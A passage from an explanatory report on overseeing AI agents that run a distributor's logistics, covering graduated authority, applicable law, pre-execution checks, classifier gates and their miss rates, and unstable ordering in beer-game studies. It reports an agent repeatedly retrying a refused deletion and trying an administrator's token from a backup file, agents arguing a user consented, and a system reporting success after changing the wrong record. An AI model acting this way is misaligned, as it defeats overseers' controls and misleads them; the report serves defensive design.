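A simulation can run the same ten weeks hundreds of times and change one thing, which no real company can do. That makes it good for finding failures and showing that an effect is possible. It cannot show how common or large the effect is in a real network, because the designer chose the demand, delays and costs. The distributor would learn more by simulating its own hubs with its own records, including days when a sorter broke. It would also need to look at the whole chain, since ordering agents can [destabilise one another](#unstable-ordering-when-agents-run-a-supply-chain)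 even when each keeps its own costs down.

### Widening and withdrawing authority

An agent can earn more authority, but only for the kind of action it has been doing well. Jarmak, writing about coding agents, recommends widening authority for one class of action at a time and keeping a separate record for each. Hundreds of good dock swaps would say nothing about purchase orders. For dock swaps, the distributor might proceed like this:

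1. It begins with shadow running, in which the agent decides on live data but the company only records its decisions. The evidence to collect is how they compare with the dispatcher's choices, and which would have worked.
2. The agent then proposes swaps, and a person accepts, edits or rejects them. The record has to include rejected and expired proposals, and what people changed.
3. Next, the agent makes a limited number of swaps alone at one hub. What counts now is the outcome: whether the truck unloaded at the new dock, and whether anyone later reversed the change.
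4. Finally, the company raises the number or adds a hub, using evidence that includes busy and disrupted days.

Approval rates are weak evidence by themselves. If a dispatcher corrects the time on every proposal and then accepts it, the agent has a 100% approval rate but would have been wrong every time on its own. Jarmak cites a practitioner's suggestion to widen an agent's authority once people approve about 95% of its proposals unchanged, and points out that no measurement supports the figure. Small samples also leave the true rate uncertain. Nine unchanged approvals out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 60% to 98%, while ninety out of a hundred narrow the range to about 83% to 94%.

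There may never be enough evidence to show that a rare action is safe to run without a person. As a rule of thumb, if *n* independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate is probably below 3/*n*. The distributor could complete 3,000 dock swaps without a failure fairly quickly, which would suggest a rate below 0.1%. It would need 300 large diversions without a failure to show a rate below 1%, which would take thirty years at ten a year. Jarmak concludes that some actions should always need a person's approval, however good the record.

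A record also applies only to the system that produced it. Jarmak would reconsider whether an action may run without a person after any change to the model, its prompt or the software around it. That rule is hard to apply to a design like C.H. Robinson's, in which one program keeps adapting the logic of later decisions. The company would have to retest after each significant change or limit what the program can adapt.

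Companies should need much less evidence to withdraw an agent's authority than to widen it, because a mistaken withdrawal mostly takes up staff time. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with other national cyber agencies, advises companies to reduce an agent's autonomy and access after failures, and to restrict its permissions automatically when it behaves unexpectedly. It also says agents should not be able to change their own privileges. An automatic rule could therefore narrow the agent's authority at once, but a person should decide whether to restore it.

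How much of the agent's permission to act without a person should be withdrawn after an error depends on the cause. If the agent misreads one supplier's order form, the company can suspend the agent's orders to that supplier. If it has been treating old yard counts as current, every action that relies on those counts is suspect, including kinds of action with no recorded errors.

### What the law requires

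The law requires human oversight of some decisions, whatever their grade. The European Union's rules are among the most detailed, and they mainly protect people rather than company budgets.

#### Decisions about workers

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI, including allocating tasks to workers based on individual behaviour or personal traits, and monitoring or evaluating workers' performance. An agent that gives the hardest runs to the drivers with the best punctuality records probably falls under the task-allocation entry, but one that gives a run to the nearest truck probably does not.

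Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. Except in certain biometric uses, the article does not require a person to approve each decision, so a human on the loop can be enough. The section on [human approval and supervision](#human-approval-and-supervision) covers how well people do this job.

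These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

The Platform Work Directive is stricter about couriers who work through digital labour platforms. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a courier's account or contract, or any decision that does equivalent harm. Quietly offering a courier no more jobs could count as equivalent harm. EU countries have until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. It would not cover the distributor's own employed drivers unless the distributor itself counted as a digital labour platform.

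Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to both groups. It restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as dismissal. It allows exceptions, for example when the automated decision is necessary for a contract, but the person can then usually ask for human intervention and contest the result. Adding a token reviewer doesn't exempt a decision from the article. In a 2023 case about drivers whom Uber had removed from its app, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the human involvement was little more than symbolic.

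#### Orders that no one has read

Contract law generally doesn't require a person to read an order before it binds the company. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, allows electronic agents to form a contract even if no one reviewed their actions. The United Nations' Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), a template for national laws, attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed otherwise.

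An automated trade may be binding even when its price is far from the market price. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal held a cryptocurrency platform liable for reversing automated trades made at about 250 times the market price. The court looked at what the programmer had known, because the program always gave the same output for the same input. That reasoning may not apply to a language model, which can give different outputs for the same input.

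The order for 8,000 units would therefore probably bind the distributor, and an internal authority limit the supplier didn't know about would be a poor defence. A better protection is to agree with suppliers in advance that orders above a certain amount take effect only when a named buyer confirms them.

#### Decisions outside these rules

Dock swaps, stock transfers, ordinary reroutes and purchase orders generally fall outside the human oversight rules for workers and personal data. Choosing between suppliers that are companies generally does too, although a sole trader may be able to rely on the GDPR. Other laws, such as those on driving hours and dangerous goods, still apply, but they govern the result and don't usually require a person to approve the agent's decision.

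Singapore's voluntary framework for agentic AI includes the scope and reversibility of actions among its risk factors, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The current version of the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator, is dated 20 May 2026 and was updated on 5 June. Appointing a sole supplier is the most consequential of the six graded actions for the distributor, which can largely decide for itself whether a person must make that appointment.

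## Checks on each action before it executes

Software outside the agent has to enforce authority limits, because an agent can misread or ignore a limit that appears only in its instructions. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested coding agents with and without a gate between them and the systems they could change. With the gate, no agent crossed a forbidden boundary, and the gate denied requests in 5 of 90 steps. With a neutral instruction file and no gate, agents crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs. These numbers are small, and the study's pre-written analysis produced no verdict. However, one agent kept trying to purge a calendar until the gate had refused it seven times, and it reported trying several credentials, including an administrator's token from a backup file. A check on the token alone might have allowed the request, as happened at PocketOS.

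Suppose the sorter at Hub A fails, and five minutes later, at 14:05, the distributor's agent proposes two actions. The first sends a truck that is outside Hub A to Hub B, two hours away. The truck's driver is in the United States and has driven 9.5 hours since last resting. The second orders 400 units from another supplier at $25 each, for a total of $10,000. Each action should go through the same sequence of checks before it executes.

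### Permissions and command format

The first check uses the agent's credential to accept or refuse each request. The agent needs its own credential, not an employee's login, so that the log shows who acted and the company can cancel the agent's access separately. The part of the agent that reroutes trucks should be able to change a destination but not a driver's hours log. The part that places orders should be able to buy from approved suppliers but not add one or change its bank details. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents that run computer systems, predicts that agents will gain authority through many narrow permissions like these, not as one all-powerful operator.

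A company could go further and grant permissions task by task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tested classifiers that read a task and grant only the permissions it seems to need. One classifier removed at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks, and another did so in 11%. Some unnecessary permissions also remained. The distributor's tasks repeat every day, so a fixed list of permissions for each kind of task would probably work better.

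Both commands pass this check, as they should. So would any harmful use of a permission that the agent is supposed to have.

The next check is whether the action fits the format of a typed command, which has named fields that each accept only one kind of value. The reroute needs a truck number, one of the six hubs and an arrival time. The order needs a supplier, an item, a whole number of units, a unit price, a currency and a delivery date. The check turns the agent's proposal into a complete command or returns an error that names the faulty field. It stops an order with no currency, but it doesn't stop an order for 4,000 units that should have been for 400, because both are well formed. Requiring the total price as well catches some of these slips, because the total has to match the quantity multiplied by the unit price.

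### Fresh data and the driver's hours

The third check is whether the facts behind the command are current. Each fact carries the time of its last update, and each kind of fact has a maximum age. If a fact is too old, the software fetches it again or rejects the command. Suppose the driver's log is 45 minutes old and shows 8.75 hours of driving. Adding two hours gives 10.75, which looks legal, but the driver has really driven 9.5 hours and would reach 11.5. For the order, the software checks the age of the figures for stock on hand, goods in transit and orders already placed.

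Fresh data can still be wrong, and it can change between the check and the action. For yard space, the check can prevent the second problem by reserving a place for each truck it approves. If Hub B has 40 free places, the check for the 41st truck will then find no free place.

The fourth check applies fixed rules. According to FMCSA's *Summary of Hours of Service Regulations*, the driver of a goods vehicle may drive for at most 11 hours after 10 consecutive hours off duty. (FMCSA is the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, the American truck safety regulator.) The Code of Federal Regulations' *Maximum driving time for property-carrying vehicles* (2021) also bars driving more than 14 hours after coming on duty, and it forbids the carrier to permit or require a breach, so the rule binds the distributor as well as the driver. If the driver came on duty 12 hours ago, the remaining driving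 time is:

$$\min(11 - 9.5,\ 14 - 12) = 1.5 \text{ hours}$$

The reroute would take two hours and bring the driver's total to 11.5, so the rule blocks it. The check should return the reason and the 1.5 hours the driver has left, so the agent can look for a safe place to park or a second driver. If the agent gives up instead, the driver is still outside a closed hub, and the check can't catch this because it only examines actions the agent proposes.

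One exception to the rule allows a driver up to two more hours in adverse driving conditions, which would cover this trip. It does not apply here because a broken sorter is not a driving condition. It might apply on a day of unexpected ice, but under FMCSA's *Hours of Service of Drivers* (2020), that depends on what the driver and the dispatcher knew about the conditions. The software would have no reliable way to establish what the dispatcher knew, so it should block the reroute and ask a person.

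Someone also has to keep the rule current. In September 2026 FMCSA granted relief from the hours rules until 15 December to drivers hauling fuel nationwide (Land Line, *FMCSA finalizes emergency relief rule*, 2026). In October it published plans for two pilot programmes, one of which would let participating drivers pause the 14-hour clock for up to three hours (The Trucker, *Rethinking the clock*). The distributor's rule table therefore needs to include start and end dates and the type of cargo, and may one day need the names of individual drivers.

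The result is also only as accurate as the travel-time estimate. A driver who has already driven 8.9 hours would reach Hub B at 10.9 hours, six minutes under the limit, so a short traffic jam would make the trip illegal. A half-hour margin would prevent most such cases, but it would also refuse some trips that would have stayed within the limit.

### Spending caps

The fifth check covers size. A cap on each order doesn't limit the total. If the distributor caps each order at $10,000, the agent's order for 400 units passes, and so do 299 more like it. Together they come to $3 million and 120,000 units, when the hub needed 8,000. This could happen without an attack. The agent might reorder every time it checks the stock record because its earlier orders haven't appeared there yet.

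A cap on the running total prevents the agent from making a large purchase without approval by splitting it into small orders. The distributor already requires a person to approve a single order for 8,000 units, which at $25 each would cost $200,000. Twenty orders for 400 units add up to the same purchase and should need approval too. With a limit of $50,000 in any 24 hours, the first five orders go through and the sixth waits for a buyer's approval.

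The details decide whether the limit works:

- It should cover the previous 24 hours, not the calendar day. Otherwise the agent could spend $50,000 just before midnight and another $50,000 just after.
- The software has to check the total and add the new order in one indivisible step. If ten orders arrive together and each finds a total of $40,000, all ten pass and the total becomes $140,000.
- The total has to cover all suppliers and all agents. A separate limit of $50,000 for each of the 120 suppliers would allow $6 million a day.
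- A cancelled order should free up money only once the supplier confirms the cancellation.

Five bad orders a day can still get through, and they would cost $1.5 million in a month, so the distributor also needs a monthly limit. The daily cap also holds up good orders once it is reached, most likely during a disruption, when the company needs them most. Separate caps for routine restocking and emergency purchases would help, provided the agent cannot choose which one an order counts against.

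### A dry run

A dry run uses a copy of the current state to list the changes a command would cause. For a reroute, the warehouse system could recalculate Hub B's dock plan with the extra truck and show that a refrigerated load would then wait fifty minutes in the yard.

The approval system for coding agents in *Shall We Approve?* (2026) runs each command inside a transaction, a set of changes that the computer can cancel as a whole, and rolls the command back if the approver blocks it. This works for files and databases, but not for a purchase order that has reached the supplier or a truck that has left the motorway.

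The order's dry run therefore has to stay within the distributor's own systems and calculate the effect on stock, storage space and cash. Unless it includes the other orders still on their way, it won't show that 120,000 units don't fit in the hub. It would also miss anything the model of the network leaves out, such as the road outside Hub B.

### A second model as a check

Some harmful commands break no written rule, but a second language model can judge whether an action fits what the person asked for. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes the best-documented example, which is for coding agents. At that time, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked the user by default to approve commands and file changes. Auto mode replaces most of those requests with a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block an action.

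Read-only tools and edits to files inside the project skip the classifier. Other actions go through up to two stages. In the first, the model answers yes or no without reasoning and is instructed to err towards blocking. If it flags the action, the model reasons through the same material in the second stage before deciding.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic withholds the agent's own explanations because they could lead the classifier to a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly agreed. It also withholds the results of commands, such as the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker could plant instructions. When Anthropic included both, the classifier did worse on overreaching actions. A version given only the commands missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

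Anthropic reports a false positive rate, the share of harmless actions that the check blocks, and a false negative rate, the share of harmful actions that it lets through:

| | False positives, 10,000 real calls | False negatives, 52 real overreaching actions | False negatives, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

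The second stage can only allow actions that the first stage flagged, so it reduces false blocks but adds misses. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misclassified the user as having agreed to it. A user who tells an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Similarly, a manager who asks the distributor's agent to keep Hub A's customers supplied has not agreed to an order for 8,000 units.

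#### The same rates at the distributor

Suppose 20 of the distributor's 20,000 daily actions are harmful. With both stages, the classifier would miss 3.4 of the harmful actions and block about 80 of the 19,980 harmless ones, so only about one block in six would be correct. With the first stage alone, it would miss 1.3 harmful actions but block about 1,700 harmless ones. That would be far too many for dock swaps, but the first stage alone might suit a small class of dangerous actions, such as moving chlorine.

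The 17% miss rate comes from about nine misses in 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%, or two to six misses a day. Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the sample excludes harm that nobody noticed.

The change from coding to logistics is a bigger problem. In coding, the danger is often visible in the command, as when it deletes something or sends data to an outside address, but "Send truck 212 to Hub B" looks the same whether the yard is empty or full. A classifier that receives no results from other systems would not have the yard count, so a logistics version would have to fetch such facts directly from the warehouse system, without going through the agent.

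Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the classifier now takes into account whether a project has unsaved work when it judges a command that could discard it. The company also added hard denials for actions the classifier should never approve, even if the user asks. In tests with attacks written by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Those attacks were synthetic and deliberately malicious, so the 7% doesn't replace the earlier 17%. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, although the classifier did better than [human reviewers](#human-approval-and-supervision) in the company's own comparison.

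In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) ran an independent test on 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios and found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic reported. They attribute the difference to a different workload, not to an error in Anthropic's figures.

The distributor would have to measure its own rates. It could use the design in *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026), which gives a guardrail model the same operation in four authorisation contexts and checks whether the verdict changes when it should. For the order, the distributor could test the guardrail with a valid approval, an expired one, an approval for another supplier, and no approval.

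It would also have to change what happens after a block. Claude Code tells the agent the reason so that it can try a safer route, but after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code brings in a person or ends the session. The distributor's agent would be blocked about 97 times a day, mostly by mistake, which is enough to reach the limit of twenty almost five times. A limit on the rate of blocks for each kind of action would be a better [circuit breaker](#falling-back-stopping-and-undoing-actions), an automatic rule that suspends actions when a measured limit is crossed.

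### Execution without duplicates

The last step must send exactly the command that passed the checks. If the agent can still change an order's quantity after the checks, it can send an order that was never checked.

Networks also lose replies. Suppose the supplier's portal accepts the order for 400 units but its confirmation never reaches the agent. The agent treats the order as failed and places it again, buying 800 units in total. Sending the reroute twice, by contrast, does no harm because the truck's destination is still Hub B.

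The usual protection against duplicate orders is an idempotency key, a unique label that stays with a command through every retry. If the supplier's system has already processed a command with that key, it returns the earlier confirmation instead of creating another order. If the supplier's system doesn't support these keys, the agent should check the portal for the order before retrying.

A key that identifies each order doesn't prevent duplicates if the agent makes a new plan, loses its record of the first order and creates another with a new key. The distributor could instead build the key from the item, the hub and the delivery date. Both orders would then have the same key, but so would a second order that the hub needed.

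### The Bounded Autonomy architecture

In April 2026, Sohail and Haider (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, described a working system that contains much of this sequence. It sits between a language model and a business application that manages customer records. Each thing that the model can do has a contract, which lists the required fields, the permission needed, the validation rules and the function that carries out the action. A request then goes through these steps:

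1. The software works out which actions the current user may take and shows the model only those. If a permission check fails with an error, the action stays hidden.
2. The model proposes an action and fills in the fields.
3. The software checks the permission again, looks for missing fields and applies the same validation rules that human users face.
4. If a name matches several records, the software returns the candidates and waits for a choice.
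5. Sensitive or multi-step work stops at an approval gate, where the action waits until a person accepts or rejects it.
6. The application carries out the action through its ordinary services, so its own access controls still apply. The model has no direct route to the database.

Sohail and Haider ran 25 scenarios once each with GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model, then repeated them with permission filtering, validation and the approval gate switched off. The full system completed 23 tasks with no unsafe changes, while the reduced system completed 17 and changed the wrong record twice. In one scenario, a user asked to change the phone number for "John" when three clients had that name. The full system asked which John the user meant, but the reduced system changed the wrong client's number and reported success. The application's own controls could not catch this error because the user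 had permission and the data was valid.

The difference between two unsafe changes and none, in 25 trials each, could easily be chance. A person had to step in during 8 of the 25 scenarios with the full system, so some of its safety came from people. At that rate, people would have to step in 6,400 times a day at the distributor, though the real rate would be much lower because Sohail and Haider deliberately chose awkward scenarios. They also switched off all three layers together, so the results don't show how much each one contributes.

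Sohail and Haider conclude that safety checks made the system more useful as well as safer. Their evidence is convincing for incomplete requests. When the full system reported that an email address and a phone number were missing, the model asked for them and finished in one round. When the reduced system returned a general error, the model needed three rounds. The evidence from multi-step tasks is less clear. All the automatically approved tasks failed, which they attribute to the lack of a pause for review, but the switch that skipped the approvals could itself have caused the failures.

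The distributor's contracts need testing too. A badly written contract for updating clients caused five validation failures in a row until the developers corrected it. In a logistics network, a similar error could block every reroute when a sorter fails.

### Whether one layer could be enough

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that no single layer of enforcement, however well built, can make an agent safe. They divide safety into three questions that need information available at different times. The first is whether the plan matches the user's intent and the rules, which can be checked before anyone looks at the state of the world. The second is whether the world is in a state where the agent may act, which requires current data. The third is whether the system can carry out the plan safely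 as it unfolds, which depends on information that emerges only during execution.

Suppose an agent tries to reroute a truck to Hub B at 14:05. The software can confirm that the agent is allowed to reroute a single truck, but it needs a fresh yard count to determine whether Hub B has room. A check that runs only at 14:05 can't detect an accident that closes the road at 15:30.

But this shows only that the distributor has to check at several times. A single program could do that by checking the reroute at 14:05 and again every ten minutes. Bensalem and colleagues anticipate this reply, saying that such a program still contains the three stages. That is fair, but counting such a program as three stages makes their claim true almost by definition.

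The layered design suits a purchase order less well than it suits its running example, a care robot. The robot's third layer can still slow an arm or stop a wheel after an action has begun. Once the agent has sent an order, the company can only try to cancel it, so nearly all the protection for purchases has to come before execution.

There is little direct evidence. Bensalem and colleagues cite a benchmark in which none of sixteen agents scored above 60% for safety, but they accept that this doesn't prove their argument. The wrong-John error is a better example because it passed several sound controls, and catching it required a different kind of check.

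Their arithmetic also corrects a common mistake about layers. If each of the three guarantees holds for 99% of actions, all three hold together for at least:

$$0.99 + 0.99 + 0.99 - 2 = 0.97$$

So up to 3% of actions, or 600 of the distributor's 20,000 a day, could fail somewhere. The miss rates don't multiply to one in a million, because each layer checks something different. For example, an accurate yard count doesn't show whether a driver has hours left.

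The miss rates of two checks can be multiplied only when the checks look for the same fault and fail independently. Two such checks that each miss 10% of bad orders would together miss 1%. If both use the same language model, they may fail on the same orders and together miss almost 10%. A spending cap complements a model-based check better than a second model would, because it doesn't depend on interpreting the manager's intentions.

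Nobody can yet put reliable numbers into the formula for a real agent, because each step depends on the ones before it, which breaks the assumptions of standard statistical methods. The framework also covers only a single agent, while an orchestration agent often consists of many that pass work to one another. According to Anthropic, a task passed this way looks like a message from the user to the agent that receives it, and so seems fully authorised. Claude Code runs its classifier at the handover, when the classifier can still compare the task with what the user asked for. The distributor would need the same check wherever its coordinating layer hands a task to the agent that places orders.

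## Unstable ordering when agents run a supply chain

An order can pass every check in that sequence and still be part of a harmful pattern. If an agent orders too much one week and too little the next, its suppliers have to guess what it will order next, and each company further up the chain can amplify the error. Researchers mostly study this with the beer game, the simulation in which Trumpler and colleagues tested their autonomy score.

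### The beer game and the classical bullwhip

Each week, the player at each of the game's four tiers, from the retailer to the factory, decides how many cases of beer to order from the tier above or, at the factory, how many to brew. In a common version, a case in stock costs $0.50 a week and a case on back order costs $1. An order takes a week to reach the next tier, and the goods take two more weeks to come back. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and the players can't talk to one another. Customers buy four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that.

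That one change can destabilize orders along the whole chain. Suppose each tier orders whatever the tier below has just ordered, plus the size of the increase, to rebuild its stock. When sales rise from 4 cases of beer to 8, the retailer orders 12, the wholesaler 20, the distributor 36 and the factory 68, so a 4-case rise in sales raises the factory's order by 64. When the deliveries arrive, every tier has too much beer and orders collapse.

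This is the classical bullwhip effect, in which orders vary more from week to week at each tier up the chain. If $q_{k,t}$ is the order that tier $k$ places in week $t$, the effect is present when this ratio is above 1:

$$B_k = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_t(q_{k,t})}{\mathrm{Var}_t(q_{k-1,t})}$$

Reasonable habits cause some unstable ordering, such as ordering in large batches or stocking up before a price rise. People also tend to forget goods they have ordered but not yet received. Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, found the same tendency in language models.

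### Agent bullwhip

A language model can answer the same question differently each time. If four agents play the beer game twice with the same customers, they will place different orders. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, use the term agent bullwhip for the growth of these differences up the chain and over time. To measure it, they play the same game many times and compare the orders that each tier places in the same week of different runs, *r*:

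$$\Psi_k(t) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_r(q_{k,t}^{(r)})}{\mathrm{Var}_r(q_{k-1,t}^{(r)})}$$

Unlike the classical ratio, which is based on variance across weeks within one run, this ratio is based on variance across runs in the same week. A similar ratio divides a tier's variance across runs in one week by its variance the week before, and a value above 1 means the runs are diverging.

Suppose the variance of the retailer's week 15 orders across runs is 4, and it triples at each tier. It is then 12 for the wholesaler, 36 for the distributor and 108 for the factory, 27 times the retailer's. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so it grows from 2 cases to about 10. If the average order is 8 cases, the retailer nearly always orders between 4 and 12, but the factory might brew nothing in one run and 20 cases in another.

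The tripling is invented, but a simplified model in the paper can produce it. In that model, each tier aims to have enough stock for $\theta$ weeks of forecast demand, and its forecast gives the latest order a weight of $\lambda$. On average, each tier then multiplies the variance it receives by:

$$\Gamma = 1 + 2\theta\lambda + \frac{2\theta^2\lambda^2}{2-\lambda}$$

With $\theta = 3$ and $\lambda = 0.24$, $\Gamma$ is about 3. If every tier also adds the same amount of its own randomness, the factory's variance is at least 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 times the retailer's. Longer delivery times raise $\theta$ and make the problem worse, while slower-reacting forecasts lower $\lambda$ and reduce it. The model allows negative orders. Long and colleagues don't claim that language models follow its ordering rule.

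#### Demand and decisions

In practice, customer demand varies too. Long and colleagues therefore split the variance of an order into two parts, where *D* is the path of customer demand:

$$\mathrm{Var}(q_{k,t}) = \mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}[q_{k,t} \mid D]\big) + \mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}(q_{k,t} \mid D)\big]$$

The variance in orders has two parts, one from demand and one from the agents' own decisions. Suppose quiet and busy seasons are equally likely. In quiet seasons a factory's order averages 8 cases, with a variance of 9 across runs. In busy seasons it averages 20, with a variance of 25. Each average is 6 cases from their midpoint, so the demand-driven variance is 6 squared, or 36. The decision-driven variance is the average of 9 and 25, or 17. Better information about customers could reduce the demand-driven variance, but the decision-driven variance would remain even if every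 tier knew exactly what customers would buy.

The paper is a little inconsistent about what agent bullwhip means. Its formal definition holds demand fixed, which leaves only the decision-driven part, but elsewhere the term covers both parts. All the experiments use fixed demand, so they measure the decision-driven part. In one, customers bought four cases every week, but orders still became more variable further up the chain and over time.

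### Results for three models

In the main experiment, one copy of the same model ran each tier. Each copy saw its own stock, backlog, latest delivery and incoming order, and replied with a number of cases. Long and colleagues ran the same 25 weeks 30 times for each model:

| Model | Mean cost of the whole chain | Worst run | Standard deviation as a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | $3,927 | $8,644 | 45% |
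| Llama 4 Maverick | $4,026 | $8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | $1,585 | $2,847 | 26% |

GPT-5 mini's worst run cost more than twice its average, so a company that tested it only once could easily have missed the problem. Qwen-3 4B, a very small model, had the lowest and least variable costs, and even its worst run cost less than the average run of either of the other models.

The paper reports some results inconsistently. The text gives the range of variation as 26% to 45%, but the table lists 52% for Llama 4 Maverick. The text also attributes the headline result, a cost 80% below that of student teams, to Qwen-3 4B, while the appendix attributes it to an older model, Qwen2.5 3B. These errors don't change the pattern in the table above, but it is unclear which model achieved the 80% lower cost.

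The 80% saving also depends on using the students' mean cost. In the 20-week game, eleven student teams at Georgia Tech had a mean cost of $3,207, against $652 for the best AI setup. A few teams with very high costs raised that mean. The median team spent $1,735, which makes the saving 62%, and the best team spent $695.50. For the 25-week game, the paper gives a student mean of $6,739, though the six totals it lists average $6,239. The median of those six is about $3,530, which is less than GPT-5 mini's mean.

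The researchers left out one extreme student team from each game, with costs of $208,920 and $79,878.50, so people can fail badly too. The students' costs varied more than the agents', but they came from different teams, and one team can't play 30 times without learning. The experiment therefore shows that the agents were unstable, but it can't show that they were less stable than people.

Averages had hidden this instability before. *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous* (2025), an article by four of the paper's six authors, reported savings of up to 67% from an earlier round of the same work, and their summary of the article said that the agents "overcame the bullwhip effect".

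### Remedies

Two remedies clearly helped Qwen-3 4B in the 25-week game. The figures for the spending cap follow from the percentage reductions in the paper:

| Remedy | Mean cost | Worst run | Standard deviation as a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,585 | $2,847 | 26% |
| Spending cap | about $1,240 | about $1,570 | 12% |
| One model trained on all four tiers | $952 | $1,353 | 13% |

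#### Spending caps

The cap limited each agent's total spending to twice total customer demand. Customers buy 184 cases in 25 weeks, so if the cap counts cases, each agent could order 368. The cap stops an agent that has run out of stock from placing a huge order. In the 20-week game, a cap also cut the mean cost by 25% for GPT-5 mini and by 41% for Llama 4 Maverick.

For Qwen, the saving was 3% over 20 weeks and 22% over 25 weeks. The gap could arise because orders have more time to diverge in the longer game, or because it is unclear which Qwen model was used.

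The researchers knew the total demand in advance, which a company never does. A single cap for the whole period also lets an agent spend the full amount in a few bad weeks. A rolling limit, like the one [on the distributor's purchases](#checks-on-each-action-before-it-executes), avoids that, though it too can delay necessary orders.

#### Sharing information

When a central program told every tier what customers had bought that week, the mean cost fell by 18% for GPT-5 mini, 25% for Llama 4 Maverick and 7% for Qwen. These savings don't show whether the runs became more alike. Adding five weeks of demand history and an analysis of how demand varied helped GPT-4o mini, an older model, but the newer models did worse with it than with current demand alone. Sharing data on stock levels or goods in transit helped little and often made the swings larger.

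Other researchers got better results from sharing stock data. Jiang and colleagues gave agents the stock and backlog of the other tiers, and order variance fell in every mix of models they tried. *AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) measured the ratio of the standard deviations of orders at neighbouring tiers. Sharing information about partners cut that ratio from 13.78 to 4.45 for Qwen-2.5 in one setting, though it also led GPT-4o to copy its partners' orders. The studies used different models and measures, so a company would have to test which data helps its own agents.

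#### Majority votes

Long and colleagues asked the model for each order 10 or 100 times and took the most common answer, but neither number of samples made the runs noticeably more alike. If the differences between runs were just random noise around a sensible order, this should have removed most of them. Their main explanation is that the model has no sound ordering policy, so more samples repeat the same bad reasoning.

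That explains why the orders are poor, but not why they differ between runs, since a consistently bad policy would make the same mistake every time. Close votes may explain the differences better. If 8 cases and 20 cases each get about 40 of the 100 votes, the winner is still random, and the rest of the chain amplifies the difference. According to the paper's appendix, voting helps only if it removes nearly all of the randomness.

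More discussion among agents isn't a reliable fix either. *EnterpriseBench* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine ways of organising an agent that played only the retailer. Letting several agents discuss each order gave the lowest cost of the nine with DeepSeek-V3 and the highest with GPT-4.1.

#### Training

The training method runs a batch of simulated games, compares their costs, and adjusts the model to make the decisions that led to lower costs more likely. Long and colleagues trained one shared Qwen model on all four tiers with random demand, then tested it on the standard demand pattern. No order in the test reached 100 cases.

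The paper also tested four separate models, each trained only on its own tier's costs. Extreme orders remained, and the chain cost more than with the untrained model. The paper concludes that training needs information about costs across the whole system. That may be true, but the version that brought the mean down to $952 also judged each decision by that agent's own later costs. It differed from the failed version mainly in pooling the experience of all four tiers in one model, which probably also gave that model about four times as many decisions to learn from. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of combining the tiers' experience from the effect of having more data.

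The distributor with 400 trucks could train a shared model for its own six hubs, but it could not train its suppliers' agents. Upgrading a single agent might even raise the whole chain's cost. When Jiang and colleagues put a stronger model at one tier above the retailer and shared no information, that tier's cost fell but the chain's total cost rose.

The study also tested a simple formula that sets each order from recent demand, stock and goods on the way. It found no statistically significant bullwhip, though the sample was too small to rule out a small effect. Still, a company could let a formula like this set routine quantities and use the language model only to propose exceptions.

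### What to monitor instead of single orders

Suppose the distributor's customers buy 1,150 units of a product one week and 1,250 the next, and keep alternating. The agent orders 600 units in the first week, then 1,800, 700 and 1,700, in batches of no more than 400. At $25 a unit, no batch exceeds the $10,000 cap on each order, and even the largest week's total of $45,000 is below the $50,000 limit for any 24 hours. Orders also average 1,200 units a week, the same as sales. But the variance of weekly orders is 122 times that of sales, and the distributor's orders to its supplier triple in the second week and fall by more than half in the third.

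The fault lies in the sequence, which no check on a single order can see. The distributor would need to track at least the following:

- **Order variance relative to sales variance, for each product, over the past couple of months.** Batch ordering can push this above 1 without any harm, so the alarm level should come from the years before the agent took over.
- **Stock on hand plus goods on order minus backlog, in weeks of sales.** If this climbs while the agent keeps ordering, the agent is probably ignoring deliveries that are already on the way.
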